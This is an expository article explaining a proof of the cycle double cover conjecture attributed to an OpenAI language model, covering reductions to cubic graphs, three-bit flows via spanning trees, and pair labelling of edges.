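# How GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture works

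## The conjecture and the outline of the proof

The cycle double cover conjecture concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is roughly that if no line is the only link between two parts of a graph, then some list of closed loops together runs along every line exactly twice. It had been in print since 1973 and had become one of the best-known open problems in graph theory. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, a three-page note released on 10 July 2026, settled it with an argument that came from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The argument is elementary and, apart from a few older results that it cites, uses only addition modulo 2 and some linear algebra.

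### Graphs, cycles and bridges

A *graph* consists of finitely many points, called *vertices*, and *edges*, each of which joins two different vertices. Several edges may join the same two vertices; such edges are called *parallel*. (Some authors also allow loops, which are edges from a vertex to itself. We can leave them out here because each loop can be listed twice as a cycle of its own.) The *degree* of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Every vertex has degree two in a triangle and degree three in K₄, the graph with four vertices and one edge between every two of them.

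A *cycle* is a connected subgraph in which every vertex has degree two. A triangle is a cycle, and so is a pair of parallel edges, but a single edge walked there and back is not.

An *even subgraph* is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times. Every cycle is an even subgraph, but some even subgraphs are not cycles. One example is the bowtie, two triangles that share one vertex, where four edges meet at the shared vertex and two at each of the others. The bowtie splits into two cycles with no edge in common, and every even subgraph splits into cycles in this way. A walk along unused edges can always leave a new vertex it reaches, because the number of edges there is even, so it must eventually return to a vertex it has already passed, which closes a cycle. After that cycle is removed, the remaining edges still meet every vertex an even number of times, so one can repeat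 the procedure until no edge remains.

A *cycle double cover* of a graph is a list of cycles, repeats allowed, in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice. For a triangle, the list is the triangle itself, twice. Carmesin points out in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the bowtie has only one cover, which contains each of its two triangles twice. K₄ has more than one, because its four triangles form a cover and so do its three cycles of length four. Even subgraphs split into cycles, so a list of even subgraphs that contains every edge exactly twice also gives a cycle double cover, and such a list is usually easier to find.

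A *bridge* is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph. For example, if a single edge joins two otherwise separate triangles, that edge is a bridge. No cycle can contain a bridge, because if a cycle contained an edge from u to v, the rest of the cycle would be a second route from u to v, and removing the edge would disconnect nothing. A graph with a bridge therefore has no cycle double cover. The conjecture is that every *bridgeless* graph (one without a bridge) has a cycle double cover.

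If we add a second copy of every edge to a graph, all degrees become even, so the doubled graph splits into cycles that together use each original edge twice. Some of these cycles may consist of just an edge and its copy, which in the original graph is one edge walked there and back, not a cycle. The hard part is to find a splitting that avoids all of these false cycles at once. Overlooking them gives a two-line "proof" of the conjecture, which Zhang's textbook on the problem, *Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, sets as an exercise in finding the mistake.

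A *cubic* graph is one in which three edges meet at every vertex, as in K₄. A *3-edge-colouring* gives each edge one of three colours so that edges that meet have different colours. If K₄ has vertices a, b, c and d, one can colour ab and cd red, ac and bd blue, and ad and bc green. A *snark* is a bridgeless cubic graph with no 3-edge-colouring. Most authors add conditions to exclude trivial cases. Chan's *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture* (2009), for example, forbids parallel edges and any set of fewer than four edges whose removal separates the graph into two parts that both contain cycles. The smallest snark is the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices and fifteen edges. It consists of a pentagon, a five-pointed star inside it, and five spokes, each connecting a corner of the pentagon to a point of the star.

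### Addition modulo 2

Arithmetic modulo 2 uses only 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers, with 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. If we label the edges in a set 1 and all other edges 0, the set is an even subgraph exactly when the labels at every vertex sum to 0. The sum of two even subgraphs, which consists of the edges that lie in exactly one of them, is therefore also an even subgraph. For example, the triangles abc and abd in K₄ share the edge ab. Adding them cancels ab and leaves the cycle of length four through a, c, b and d, in that order.

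A *three-bit vector* is one of the eight strings 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. One adds two of them bit by bit, without carrying, so that 110 + 011 = 101. Any vector added to itself gives 000. Subtraction is therefore the same as addition, and two vectors sum to 000 only if they are equal. The proof relies throughout on a small consequence of this. If three nonzero vectors sum to 000, then each is the sum of the other two and all three are different, as with 100, 010 and 110. (Were two of them equal, they would cancel, and the third would have to be 000.)

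Assigning a three-bit vector to every edge is equivalent to choosing three sets of edges, one for each bit. If the vectors at every vertex sum to 000, all three sets are even subgraphs.

### Origin of the conjecture

Szekeres (1973), in *Polyhedral decompositions of cubic graphs*, called a cycle double cover of a cubic graph a "polyhedral decomposition" and, as Zhang records, left the existence of such covers as an open question. In 1978 Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh asked for a list of cycles in which every edge occurs once or twice, which looks weaker but is equivalent. The sum modulo 2 of all the cycles on such a list is an even subgraph consisting of exactly the edges that occur once. This subgraph can be split into cycles, and adding them to the list makes every edge occur twice. Paul Seymour stated the conjecture for all bridgeless graphs in 1979.

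The conjecture is probably much older than the 50 years that most news reports gave. In July 1987 the graph theorist W. T. Tutte answered a letter from Herbert Fleischner, who had asked where it came from. Tutte could not find an original reference either, and thought the conjecture had been "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". His own closest work was a paper from the late 1940s that constructs covers for cubic graphs with a 3-edge-colouring. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces the letter and concludes that the problem has been open for at least 80 years. That is a plausible reading of the letter and the 1940s paper, but Tutte named no year, and nobody has produced a written statement of the conjecture from that time.

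### Partial results and the hard case

OpenAI cites three earlier results that settle the conjecture for particular kinds of graph. The oldest idea concerns *planar* graphs, which can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The drawing divides the paper into regions called faces, including the region outside the graph. Every edge of a bridgeless planar graph has a different face on each side, so the boundaries of the faces use every edge twice. For example, the graph of a cube has twelve edges and six four-sided faces, and 6 × 4 = 2 × 12. In the bowtie, the boundary of the outer face passes through the middle vertex twice, so it is not a cycle, but one can split a graph at such vertices and treat the pieces separately.

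The same idea does not carry over to other surfaces. Every graph can be drawn without crossings on a surface with enough handles, but a face there may lie on both sides of the same edge, and then its boundary is not a cycle. Zhang shows that this can happen even for K₄ on a torus.

Szekeres observed that a 3-edge-colouring of a cubic graph directly gives a cycle double cover. Every vertex has exactly one red, one blue and one green edge, so it has degree two in the set of all red and blue edges, and this set is a collection of separate cycles. The same is true of the red and green edges, and of the blue and green edges. Each colour appears in two of these three sets, so every edge is covered exactly twice. In K₄, the three sets are the three cycles of length four. A cubic graph with a bridge therefore has no 3-edge-colouring, because the colouring would give a cycle double cover, but a bridge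 lies in no cycle.

The converse also holds, by a theorem of François Jaeger that Oum (2026) proves in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, an exposition for advanced undergraduates. If three even subgraphs contain every edge of a cubic graph exactly twice, the three edges at each vertex account for six occurrences. Each subgraph uses either none or two of these edges, so each must use two and leave one out. Colouring every edge according to the subgraph that leaves it out therefore gives a 3-edge-colouring. Allowing a fourth subgraph does not help, because if C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ contain every edge exactly twice, so do the three sums C₁ + C₂, C₁ + C₃ and C₁ + C₄. Any double cover of a snark therefore needs at least five even subgraphs, and simply combining colour classes will not produce one.

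The third and much deeper result comes from *Graphs with the circuit cover property* (Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang, 1994), which proved the conjecture for every bridgeless graph that contains no subdivision of the Petersen graph. A *subdivision* of a graph is a copy of it with extra vertices possibly placed along its edges. The paper treats a more general problem, which prescribes how many cycles should use each edge. Two conditions are necessary. Whenever a set of edges separates the graph into two sides, the prescribed numbers on that set must have an even total, because a cycle crosses between the sides an even number of times. No edge in the set may carry more than half of that total, because a cycle that crosses by one edge has to return by another. The paper shows that these conditions are sufficient for every prescription exactly when the graph contains no Petersen subdivision. In the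 Petersen graph itself, prescribing 2 on each spoke and 1 on each edge of the pentagon and the star meets both conditions, but no collection of cycles achieves it. The Petersen graph does have a cycle double cover, which corresponds to prescribing 2 on every edge, but the general theorem cannot be used to prove the conjecture for graphs that contain a Petersen subdivision.

It was known long before 2026 that proving the conjecture for cubic graphs proves it for all graphs. The colouring result then leaves only snarks, and the 1994 theorem leaves only those that contain a Petersen subdivision. Fiol, Mazzuoccolo and Steffen (2018) note that many hard conjectures in graph theory similarly reduce to cubic graphs and are trivial for those with a 3-edge-colouring. One approach was to show that a smallest counterexample could contain no short cycles. Chan reports that Andreas Huck used a computer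 to help rule out all cycles of fewer than twelve edges. But Martin Kochol had already constructed snarks whose shortest cycle is arbitrarily long, so raising the bound step by step could never have proved the conjecture.

### The published proof in outline

OpenAI timed the proof's release to coincide with the public launch of GPT-5.6, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. It also published the prompt. The model ran 64 subagents in parallel and took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves...*. OpenAI's statement of AI use describes the proof as "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra". Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote up the proof, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Several groups have since verified the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

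The central idea is to loosen the notion of a colouring. Each edge receives two colours instead of one, and every colour must occur an even number of times at every vertex. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, calls this an edge-bicolouring and notes that a graph has one exactly when it has a cycle double cover. Given an edge-bicolouring, the edges of each colour form an even subgraph, and every edge lies in two of these subgraphs. Conversely, giving each cycle of a cover its own colour produces an edge-bicolouring. The proof uses the eight three-bit vectors as its colours.

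A smallest graph without a cycle double cover would have to be cubic, so the proof only has to handle bridgeless cubic graphs. A theorem from the 1970s guarantees that each edge of such a graph can be given a nonzero three-bit vector so that the three vectors at each vertex sum to 000. The proof replaces each vector with a pair of three-bit labels that differ by that vector, chosen so that at every vertex each label appears on two of the three edges or on none. The edges with any given label then form a collection of separate cycles. Such pairs are easy to choose at one vertex, but the choices made at the two ends of an edge may disagree. The last step therefore writes the condition that they agree as a system of linear equations modulo 2. A count shows that this system always has a solution, because each edge contributes once from each end and the two contributions cancel.

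## Reducing the problem to cubic graphs

The main argument works only for cubic graphs, so a separate step must extend the result to all other bridgeless graphs. For this step, OpenAI cites a proposition from François Jaeger's 1985 survey without proving it. (Zhang credits the reduction to Seymour's 1979 paper.) Kintali (2026) gives a proof in *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers Part I* that needs little beyond the definitions. The proof turns any bridgeless graph into a larger cubic graph, then converts a cycle double cover of the cubic graph into one of the original.

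### Replacing each vertex by a ring

Let G be a bridgeless graph. As before, we can set loops aside. Removing them cannot create a bridge, because no path between two different vertices uses a loop. We can also remove vertices without edges. Every remaining vertex has degree at least two, since the only edge at a vertex of degree one would be a bridge.

We now replace every vertex v of degree d with a *ring*, which is a cycle through d new vertices. We attach the d edges that met at v to the ring, one to each new vertex, in any order. The resulting graph H contains the old edges, which come from G and run between different rings, and the new ring edges. Two ring edges and one old edge meet at every vertex of H, so H is cubic. If G has m edges, H has 2m vertices (one for each end of an old edge) and 3m edges.

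We also need H to be bridgeless. An edge is a bridge exactly when it lies on no cycle, so we need to show that every edge of H lies on a cycle. Each ring edge lies on its ring. An old edge e lies on a cycle in G because G is bridgeless. At each vertex of this cycle, the two cycle edges that meet in G end at different vertices of the same ring in H, and we can connect them by following the ring in either direction. Doing this at every vertex of the cycle gives a cycle in H that contains e.

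Suppose H has a cycle double cover, and let Z be one of its cycles. We shrink every ring back to the vertex it came from. If Z is a ring, none of its edges remain, so we discard it. Otherwise Z alternates between old edges and stretches of ring edges. Each stretch stays within one ring, so the old edges immediately before and after it meet at the same vertex of G. The old edges of Z therefore form a *closed trail* in G, a walk that ends where it began and uses no edge twice.

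A closed trail enters and leaves each vertex equally often, so it is an even subgraph and splits into cycles. Each old edge lies in exactly two cycles of the cover of H. Each of these two occurrences ends up in exactly one cycle of G, so the resulting cycles contain every edge of G exactly twice.

### A vertex of degree four

Let m be the middle vertex of the bowtie, and let the two triangles be mab and mcd. Since m has degree four, we replace it with a ring of four new vertices A, B, C and D, in that order, and attach the edges from a, b, c and d to them respectively. We leave a, b, c and d as they are for now. The new graph consists of the ring, a route from A through a and b to B, and a route from C through c and d to D. It has the following cycle double cover.

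| Cycle in the expanded graph | What remains after shrinking the ring |
|---|---|
| A–a–b–B–A | the triangle mab |
| C–c–d–D–C | the triangle mcd |
| A–a–b–B–C–c–d–D–A | the whole bowtie, as a closed trail |
| A–B–C–D–A | nothing |

The closed trail in the third row passes through m twice, so it is not a cycle, but it splits into the two triangles. The result contains each triangle twice and is the bowtie's only cycle double cover.

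A cycle in H does not always shrink to a cycle in G, as the third row shows, so the proof cannot assume that it does. The problem arises only at vertices of degree four or more. A cycle uses two old edges each time it passes through a ring, so it can pass at most once through a ring with three old edges.

### Rings of length two

The vertices a, b, c and d have degree two, so the full construction replaces each of them with a ring of length two, which is two new vertices joined by two parallel edges. If only one edge joined the new vertices, each would have degree two and H would not be cubic. A version of the proof that allows only graphs without parallel edges therefore fails here.

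The pair of parallel edges also has to count as a cycle, a convention that OpenAI states at the start of its proof. In the bowtie, two cycles of the cover pass through a, the ones in the first and third rows of the table. Each can use only one of the two parallel edges in the ring at a. The two edges need four occurrences in total, and the ring itself, listed once as a cycle, supplies the missing two. Without the convention, H would have no cycle double cover. With all five vertices expanded, H has 12 vertices and 18 edges, and its cover consists of the four cycles in the table, suitably lengthened, and the four rings of length two.

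Deleting each vertex of degree two and merging its two edges into one would avoid these rings, but it can also produce parallel edges. In the example, the route from A through a and b to B would become a second edge between A and B.

### A smallest counterexample

Oum reaches a stronger conclusion by a different approach. A graph is *3-edge-connected* if it stays connected after any one or two edges are removed. Oum shows that if the conjecture were false, a counterexample with the fewest edges would be cubic and 3-edge-connected. It is therefore enough to prove the conjecture for such graphs.

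Let G be a smallest counterexample, so every bridgeless graph with fewer edges has a cycle double cover. G is connected, since otherwise one of its components would be a smaller counterexample. G also has no loops, since deleting one would leave a smaller counterexample.

Suppose that removing two edges e and f separates G into two sides. *Contract* e, which means deleting it and merging its two ends into one vertex w. Contraction creates no bridges, so the smaller graph has a cycle double cover. Its two sides now meet only at w and along f. A cycle that contains f must therefore return through w, while a cycle that avoids f stays on one side. Now pull w apart again and insert e into the two cycles that contain f. This puts e in exactly two cycles and changes nothing else, so G has a cycle double cover after all, which is a contradiction. (If e and f are parallel, contracting e turns f into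 a loop. In that case we replace the two copies of the loop by two copies of the cycle formed by e and f.)

G is therefore 3-edge-connected, so all its vertices have degree at least three. To deal with vertices of degree four or more, Oum uses a lemma of Herbert Fleischner about *splitting off* edges. Splitting off two edges vx and vy from a vertex v means deleting them and adding a new edge from x to y. The new graph has one edge fewer, but a bad choice of edges can create a bridge. For example, suppose that v has two edges into a part X of the graph and two into a part Y, and that the only other edge leaving X is f, which goes to Y. If we split off the two edges into X, f becomes a bridge. Splitting off one edge into X and one into Y avoids this.

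*Fleischner's splitting lemma* guarantees a good choice of edges to split off. Let v be a vertex of degree at least four in a connected bridgeless graph, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be three edges at v whose removal leaves the graph connected. Then splitting off either e₁ and e₂ or e₂ and e₃ gives a connected bridgeless graph. Oum states the lemma without proof, but shows that a 3-edge-connected graph has three suitable edges at v. If the graph stays connected without v, one edge is enough to keep v attached, so at least three others can be removed. If deleting v splits the graph into several pieces, at least three edges join v to each piece, and keeping one edge per piece leaves at least four others.

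If G had a vertex v of degree at least four, we could therefore split off two of its edges, vx and vy, and obtain a smaller bridgeless graph, which has a cycle double cover. In the two cycles that contain the new edge xy, we replace xy with the path from x through v to y. If one of these cycles already passed through v, it becomes a closed trail that visits v twice, and it splits into cycles as in the bowtie. G would again have a cycle double cover, so all its vertices must have degree three.

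This version does not use rings of length two. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) points out that parallel edges in a cubic graph force a cut of one or two edges, unless the component consists of two vertices and three parallel edges. If exactly two edges join u and v, each of these vertices has one other edge, and removing those two other edges separates u and v from the rest.

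### What the stronger conclusion is good for

The next step of the proof needs the nonzero three-bit vectors mentioned in the outline. OpenAI cites a theorem that these vectors exist for every bridgeless graph, and Kintali derives that theorem from Seymour's 6-flow theorem and a theorem of Tutte. For 3-edge-connected graphs, Oum gives a short elementary proof from a classical theorem on spanning trees. The ring construction does not guarantee that H is 3-edge-connected, because two edges that separate G also separate H.

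Oum's version therefore replaces the general flow theorem with the spanning-tree theorem and Fleischner's lemma. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to produce a computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof. Its 5,713 lines of Lean assume only the same two results and the fact that even subgraphs split into cycles.

We can avoid Fleischner's lemma by combining the two approaches. The ring construction shows that if the conjecture were false, some bridgeless cubic graph would have no cycle double cover. Take a smallest such graph, and suppose that two edges separate it. Cut both edges in the middle and, on each side, join the two loose ends into a new edge. The two ends on each side belong to different vertices, since otherwise the third edge at their common vertex would be a bridge. Both sides are now smaller bridgeless cubic graphs, so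 they have cycle double covers. In each cover, two cycles contain the new edge. We can cut these cycles open there and use the two original edges to join each one to a cycle from the other side. This would give the smallest graph a cycle double cover, so no two edges can separate it.

### Whether the proof reduces to snarks

OpenAI mentions Jaeger's observation that a smallest counterexample must be a snark, but the proof does not reduce the conjecture to snarks. A smallest counterexample has no 3-edge-colouring, because such a colouring would give a cycle double cover. Chan's stricter definition of a snark also requires that no three edges separate the graph into two parts that both contain cycles. Suppose that three edges did. Contracting each part in turn to a single vertex would give two graphs smaller than the counterexample, so both would have cycle double covers. In each graph, the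 three edges meet at the contracted vertex. Each edge lies in two cycles, and each cycle through the vertex uses two of the edges, so every pair of these edges lies in exactly one cycle. Joining the cycles from the two graphs that use the same pair then gives a cover of the original graph.

A good deal of earlier work tried to narrow down the smallest counterexample further. Zhang lists several more properties it would need, such as having no path through all its vertices. *Generation and Properties of Snarks* instead tested snarks directly, using a computer search to generate every snark with at most 36 vertices. Some of the strongest versions of the conjecture held for all of them.

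OpenAI's proof uses none of these results. OpenAI returns to Jaeger's observation only to remark that a 3-edge-colouring is a special case of the pairs of labels that the proof constructs. After the reduction, the same argument applies to every loopless bridgeless cubic graph, whether or not the graph has a 3-edge-colouring or a short cycle, so it covers both K₄ and the Petersen graph. It also covers many graphs that Chan's definition of a snark excludes. For example, applying the ring construction to the Petersen graph replaces each of the ten vertices with a triangle that is joined to the rest of the graph by only three edges, so the resulting graph is not a snark in Chan's sense.

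## Labelling the edges with three-bit vectors

After the reduction to cubic graphs, the proof needs a nonzero three-bit vector on every edge such that the vectors at each vertex sum to 000. Such a labelling is an example of a *flow*. A flow is like a current in a network of wires, where as much current leaves each junction as enters it.

### Flows over a group

The values of a flow come from an *abelian group*, a set with an addition that follows the usual rules: the order of the terms does not matter, there is a zero, and every element x has a negative −x. The integers, the integers modulo k and the three-bit vectors are examples.

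Once each edge of a graph is given a direction, a flow assigns an element f(e) of the group to each edge e so that, at every vertex, the values on the outgoing edges have the same sum as the values on the incoming edges. The flow is *nowhere-zero* if no edge has the value zero.

The choice of directions doesn't matter, because if we reverse an edge and replace its value x by −x, the equations at both ends still hold and a nonzero value stays nonzero. A three-bit vector is its own negative, so reversing an edge doesn't change its value. We can therefore drop the directions and move all the terms of each equation to one side. A *nowhere-zero three-bit flow* assigns a nonzero three-bit vector f(e) to each edge e so that the vectors at every vertex sum to 000.

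The vectors on the edges that leave any set X of vertices also sum to 000. This follows from adding up the equations at all the vertices in X. An edge with both ends in X appears twice and cancels, so only the edges with one end in X remain. A bridge is the only edge leaving some set, so its vector must be 000, and a graph with a bridge therefore has no nowhere-zero flow. If exactly two edges leave a set, they must have the same vector.

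Two bits are not enough in general. There are only three nonzero two-bit vectors, 01, 10 and 11, and three of them sum to 00 only if they are all different. Šámal (2019) points out in *Flows and cycles in graphs* that a nowhere-zero two-bit flow on a cubic graph is therefore the same as a 3-edge-colouring. Snarks have no 3-edge-colouring, so they have no such flow.

### The theorem of Kilpatrick and Jaeger

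Every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow. Kilpatrick proved this in a 1975 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture*, and François Jaeger proved it independently in 1976.

The question came from map colouring. Suppose we colour the faces of a planar graph with elements of a group so that faces on opposite sides of an edge get different colours. We then give each directed edge the colour on its left minus the colour on its right. These values form a nowhere-zero flow, because the two colours at each edge differ and, going around a vertex, we add each face's colour once and subtract it once.

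In *A Contribution to the Theory of Chromatic Polynomials* (1954), Tutte asked what remains true for graphs that cannot be drawn in the plane. He conjectured that for all large enough n, every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow modulo n. He also conjectured, more strongly, that n = 5 is large enough. The Petersen graph has no nowhere-zero flow modulo 4, so 5 would be the smallest possible value. Tutte proved that a graph with a nowhere-zero flow modulo n also has one modulo n + 1, so to prove the weaker conjecture it was enough to find one n that works for every bridgeless graph. Kilpatrick proved that n = 8 works.

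### Three spanning trees

A *spanning tree* of a graph is a connected subgraph that contains all the vertices and has no cycles. In a graph with n vertices, it has n − 1 edges. Adding any other edge of the graph to it creates exactly one cycle.

Let G be a 3-edge-connected graph. The proof finds three spanning trees of G such that no edge lies in all three. Kilpatrick obtained the trees from a theorem of Jack Edmonds about matroids, which generalise graphs. Oum presents a simpler argument that Jaeger published later.

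A cubic graph with n > 2 vertices has too few edges for three trees that share no edges. It has 3n/2 edges, while the trees would need 3(n − 1). Jaeger got around this by adding a second copy of every edge.

In 1961, Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams proved that a graph has t spanning trees, no two of which share an edge, exactly when at least t(m − 1) edges run between different parts however we divide the vertices into m nonempty parts. The condition is necessary because each tree needs at least m − 1 edges to connect the m parts. It is harder to show that the condition is sufficient, and the proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture uses this result without proving it.

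The doubled graph meets the condition for t = 3. If a partition has m ≥ 2 parts, at least three edges of G leave each part, so at least six edges leave it in the doubled graph. Summing over all parts gives at least 6m and counts each edge between parts twice. At least 3m edges therefore run between parts, which is more than the required 3(m − 1).

The doubled graph thus has three spanning trees, no two of which share an edge. None of them contains both copies of an edge, because the two copies would form a cycle. When we merge the copies again, the trees therefore become spanning trees T₁, T₂ and T₃ of G. Each edge of G had only two copies, so at least one of the three trees does not contain it.

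We next need an even subgraph F₁ that contains every edge outside T₁. Adding an edge outside T₁ to the tree creates exactly one cycle. Let F₁ be the sum modulo 2 of all these cycles. Each edge outside T₁ lies in exactly one of them, so it belongs to F₁. An edge of T₁ belongs to F₁ only if an odd number of the cycles contain it. We construct F₂ and F₃ from T₂ and T₃ in the same way.

Goemans and Wei (2009), in *Advanced Combinatorial Optimization*, give a quicker way to find F₁. Their method first selects the edges outside the tree, then takes a vertex where the tree has only one edge. If an odd number of selected edges meet at this vertex, the method selects the tree edge too. It then removes the vertex from the tree and repeats. Each step leaves one more vertex with an even number of selected edges, and later steps don't change that number. The last vertex must then be even too, because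 the degrees in any graph add up to an even number.

Finally, let the first bit of f(e) be 1 if e belongs to F₁ and 0 otherwise, and define the second and third bits in the same way from F₂ and F₃. The vectors at every vertex sum to 000 because all three sets are even subgraphs. No vector is 000, because every edge lies outside at least one tree and so belongs to the corresponding even subgraph. This proves the theorem for 3-edge-connected graphs.

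### Graphs that two edges can separate

We handle the other bridgeless graphs by induction on the number of edges, treating each component separately. Suppose that two edges e₁ and e₂ separate a connected graph G into two sides. Contracting e₁ gives a smaller bridgeless graph, which by induction has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow f. We extend this flow to G by setting f(e₁) = f(e₂).

We only have to check the two ends of e₁. On one side of G, we add up the vectors at all the vertices, leaving out e₁. Edges within the side cancel, so the total is f(e₂). Every vertex except the end of e₁ contributes 000, so the other vectors at that end sum to f(e₂). Adding f(e₁) makes the sum 000. The same argument works on the other side.

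With this extra step, the spanning-tree proof also covers the cubic graphs from the ring construction.

### A flow on K₄

Let K₄ again have vertices a, b, c and d. It is 3-edge-connected, since three edges leave each single vertex and four leave each pair. We can use these three spanning trees:

- T₁ consists of ab, bc and cd, which form a path.
- T₂ consists of ab, ac and ad, the three edges at a.
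- T₃ consists of ad, bd and cd, the three edges at d.

No edge lies in all three. The edges outside T₂ form the triangle bcd and those outside T₃ form the triangle abc. Both are already even subgraphs, so they are F₂ and F₃.

The edges outside T₁ are ac, ad and bd. They form a path from c to b, so b and c each meet only one of them. Adding ac alone to T₁ creates the triangle abc, adding ad alone creates the cycle abcd, and adding bd alone creates the triangle bcd. In the sum of these three cycles, ab and cd each occur twice and cancel, while bc occurs three times and remains. F₁ is therefore the four-cycle with edges ac, bc, bd and ad.

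| Edge | Trees that contain it | Even subgraphs that contain it | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | T₁, T₂ | F₃ | 001 |
| ac | T₂ | F₁, F₃ | 101 |
| ad | T₂, T₃ | F₁ | 100 |
| bc | T₁ | F₁, F₂, F₃ | 111 |
| bd | T₃ | F₁, F₂ | 110 |
| cd | T₁, T₃ | F₂ | 010 |

For example, the sum at a is 001 + 101 + 100 = 000, and the sum at b is 001 + 111 + 110 = 000. The sums at c and d are also 000.

The trees use nine of the twelve edges of the doubled K₄. In a doubled cubic graph with n vertices, they use 3n − 3 of the 3n edges, leaving three copies unused. All but at most three edges of the original graph therefore lie in two trees. For each of these edges, only the remaining tree ensures that its vector is nonzero.

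K₄ has 210 nowhere-zero three-bit flows in total, and the later steps of the proof work with any of them. There are 7 choices for the vector on ab and then 6 for the vector on ac, and these determine the vector on ad. The vector on bc can be any nonzero vector except those on ab and ac, which leaves 5 choices. The equations then determine the vectors on bd and cd, so the total is 7 × 6 × 5 = 210.

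### Integer flows and the 6-flow theorem

Many papers state the Kilpatrick–Jaeger theorem in terms of integers. A *nowhere-zero k-flow* is a flow whose values are nonzero integers between −(k − 1) and k − 1. By Tutte's group-flow theorem, a graph has such a flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero flow over an abelian group with k elements, whichever such group we choose. There are eight three-bit vectors, so a nowhere-zero three-bit flow exists exactly when a nowhere-zero 8-flow does.

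The number of nowhere-zero flows depends only on the size of the group, even though addition modulo 8 differs from addition of three-bit vectors. K₄, for example, also has 7 × 6 × 5 nowhere-zero flows modulo 8, because each equation excludes the same number of values. Šámal proves the claim for every graph. If we contract an edge e that is not a loop, each nowhere-zero flow on the smaller graph extends to the original graph in exactly one way, since the equation at either end of e forces its value. That value is zero exactly when the flow is also a flow on the graph with e deleted, so the number of nowhere-zero flows on the original graph is the number for the contracted graph minus the number for the graph without e. A loop can take any nonzero value. Repeating these steps until no edges remain gives a count that depends only on the number of elements in the group.

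Goemans and Wei turn a flow modulo k into an integer flow by first writing its values as integers from 1 to k − 1. The outgoing and incoming totals at a vertex may now differ, but only by a multiple of k. If some vertices have more flow going out than coming in, a directed path leads from one of them to a vertex with more coming in than going out. Reversing every edge on this path and replacing each value x on it by k − x reduces the imbalance at both ends by k and leaves the imbalance at every other vertex unchanged. Repeating this eventually balances every vertex.

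A more direct method for three-bit vectors splits each of F₁, F₂ and F₃ into cycles and sends one unit around each cycle. It then multiplies the three resulting flows by 4, 2 and 1 and adds them. Every value is between −7 and 7, and none is zero, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. On K₄, with suitable directions around the cycles and each edge directed in alphabetical order, the values on ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd are 1, 3, −4, −1, 2 and 2.

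Paul Seymour later improved the theorem from 8 to 6 in *Nowhere-zero 6-flows* (1981). A nowhere-zero 6-flow is also a nowhere-zero 8-flow, so Tutte's theorem turns it into a three-bit flow, as in Kintali's version. OpenAI notes that Seymour's result is stronger than necessary. The proof relies on every label being its own negative, which does not hold for values modulo 6, so it would have to convert the 6-flow into three-bit vectors first. The spanning trees produce such vectors directly.

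### The rule at a cubic vertex

From here on, the graph is cubic. Let x, y and z be the vectors on the three edges at a vertex. They are nonzero and sum to 000, so z = x + y and all three are different.

Together with 000, they form the set {000, x, y, x + y}. Adding two members of this set always gives another member. Such a set is a *plane* in the space of three-bit vectors, and it consists of all the vectors whose bits satisfy a single linear condition. In the flow on K₄, the vectors at a are the nonzero vectors whose middle bit is 0, and those at d are the nonzero vectors whose last bit is 0. The vectors at b have equal first and second bits, and those at c have equal first and last bits.

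There are seven planes of this kind. Without 000, they are the lines of the *Fano plane*, a geometry whose points are the seven nonzero vectors. Each line contains three points, and any two points lie on exactly one line. A nowhere-zero three-bit flow on a cubic graph is therefore a colouring of the edges with these seven points in which the colours of the three edges at every vertex form a line.

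If the line is the same at every vertex, the flow uses only three vectors and is a 3-edge-colouring. On a snark, the line cannot be the same at every vertex. The lines at two neighbouring vertices u and v both contain the vector on the edge uv, so they either coincide or share only that vector.

### Why a flow is not yet a double cover

The three bits give three even subgraphs that together contain every edge, but not always twice. The number of subgraphs containing an edge equals the number of 1s in its vector, which can be one, two or three. In the K₄ example, F₁, F₂ and F₃ cover ab, ad and cd once, ac and bd twice, and bc three times.

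As we saw, three even subgraphs can never form a double cover of a snark. Allowing sums of F₁, F₂ and F₃ gives seven even subgraphs, counting the original three, and together they cover every edge four times. But if the flow uses all seven nonzero vectors, no selection of these sums covers every edge exactly twice, even with repeats. Each sum contains the edges labelled with four of the seven vectors, so k sums cover the seven vectors 4k times in total. A double cover would have to cover each vector twice, for a total of 14, which is not a multiple of 4.

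## Replacing each vector by a pair of labels

OpenAI's proof next replaces the vector on each edge e with a *pair label* P_e, a set of two different three-bit vectors. We call the vectors in these pairs labels because they name even subgraphs. There are eight labels, including 000.

### From pair labels to a double cover

Suppose that every edge of a loopless cubic graph has a pair of labels, chosen from a set of eight. If, at every vertex, each of the eight labels appears on two of the three edges or on none, then the graph has a cycle double cover (Lemma 2.1 in OpenAI's note).

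To prove this, let M_s be the set of edges whose pair contains the label s. Every vertex meets either two edges of M_s or none, so M_s is a collection of cycles that share no vertices. Each edge has two labels, so it lies in exactly two of the eight sets, and the cycles from all eight sets together contain it exactly twice.

This argument never adds two labels, so the labels can come from any finite set. Oum states the lemma in that form and, as in an edge-bicolouring, requires only that each label appear an even number of times at every vertex. Since three edges meet at each vertex, each label appears there either twice or not at all.

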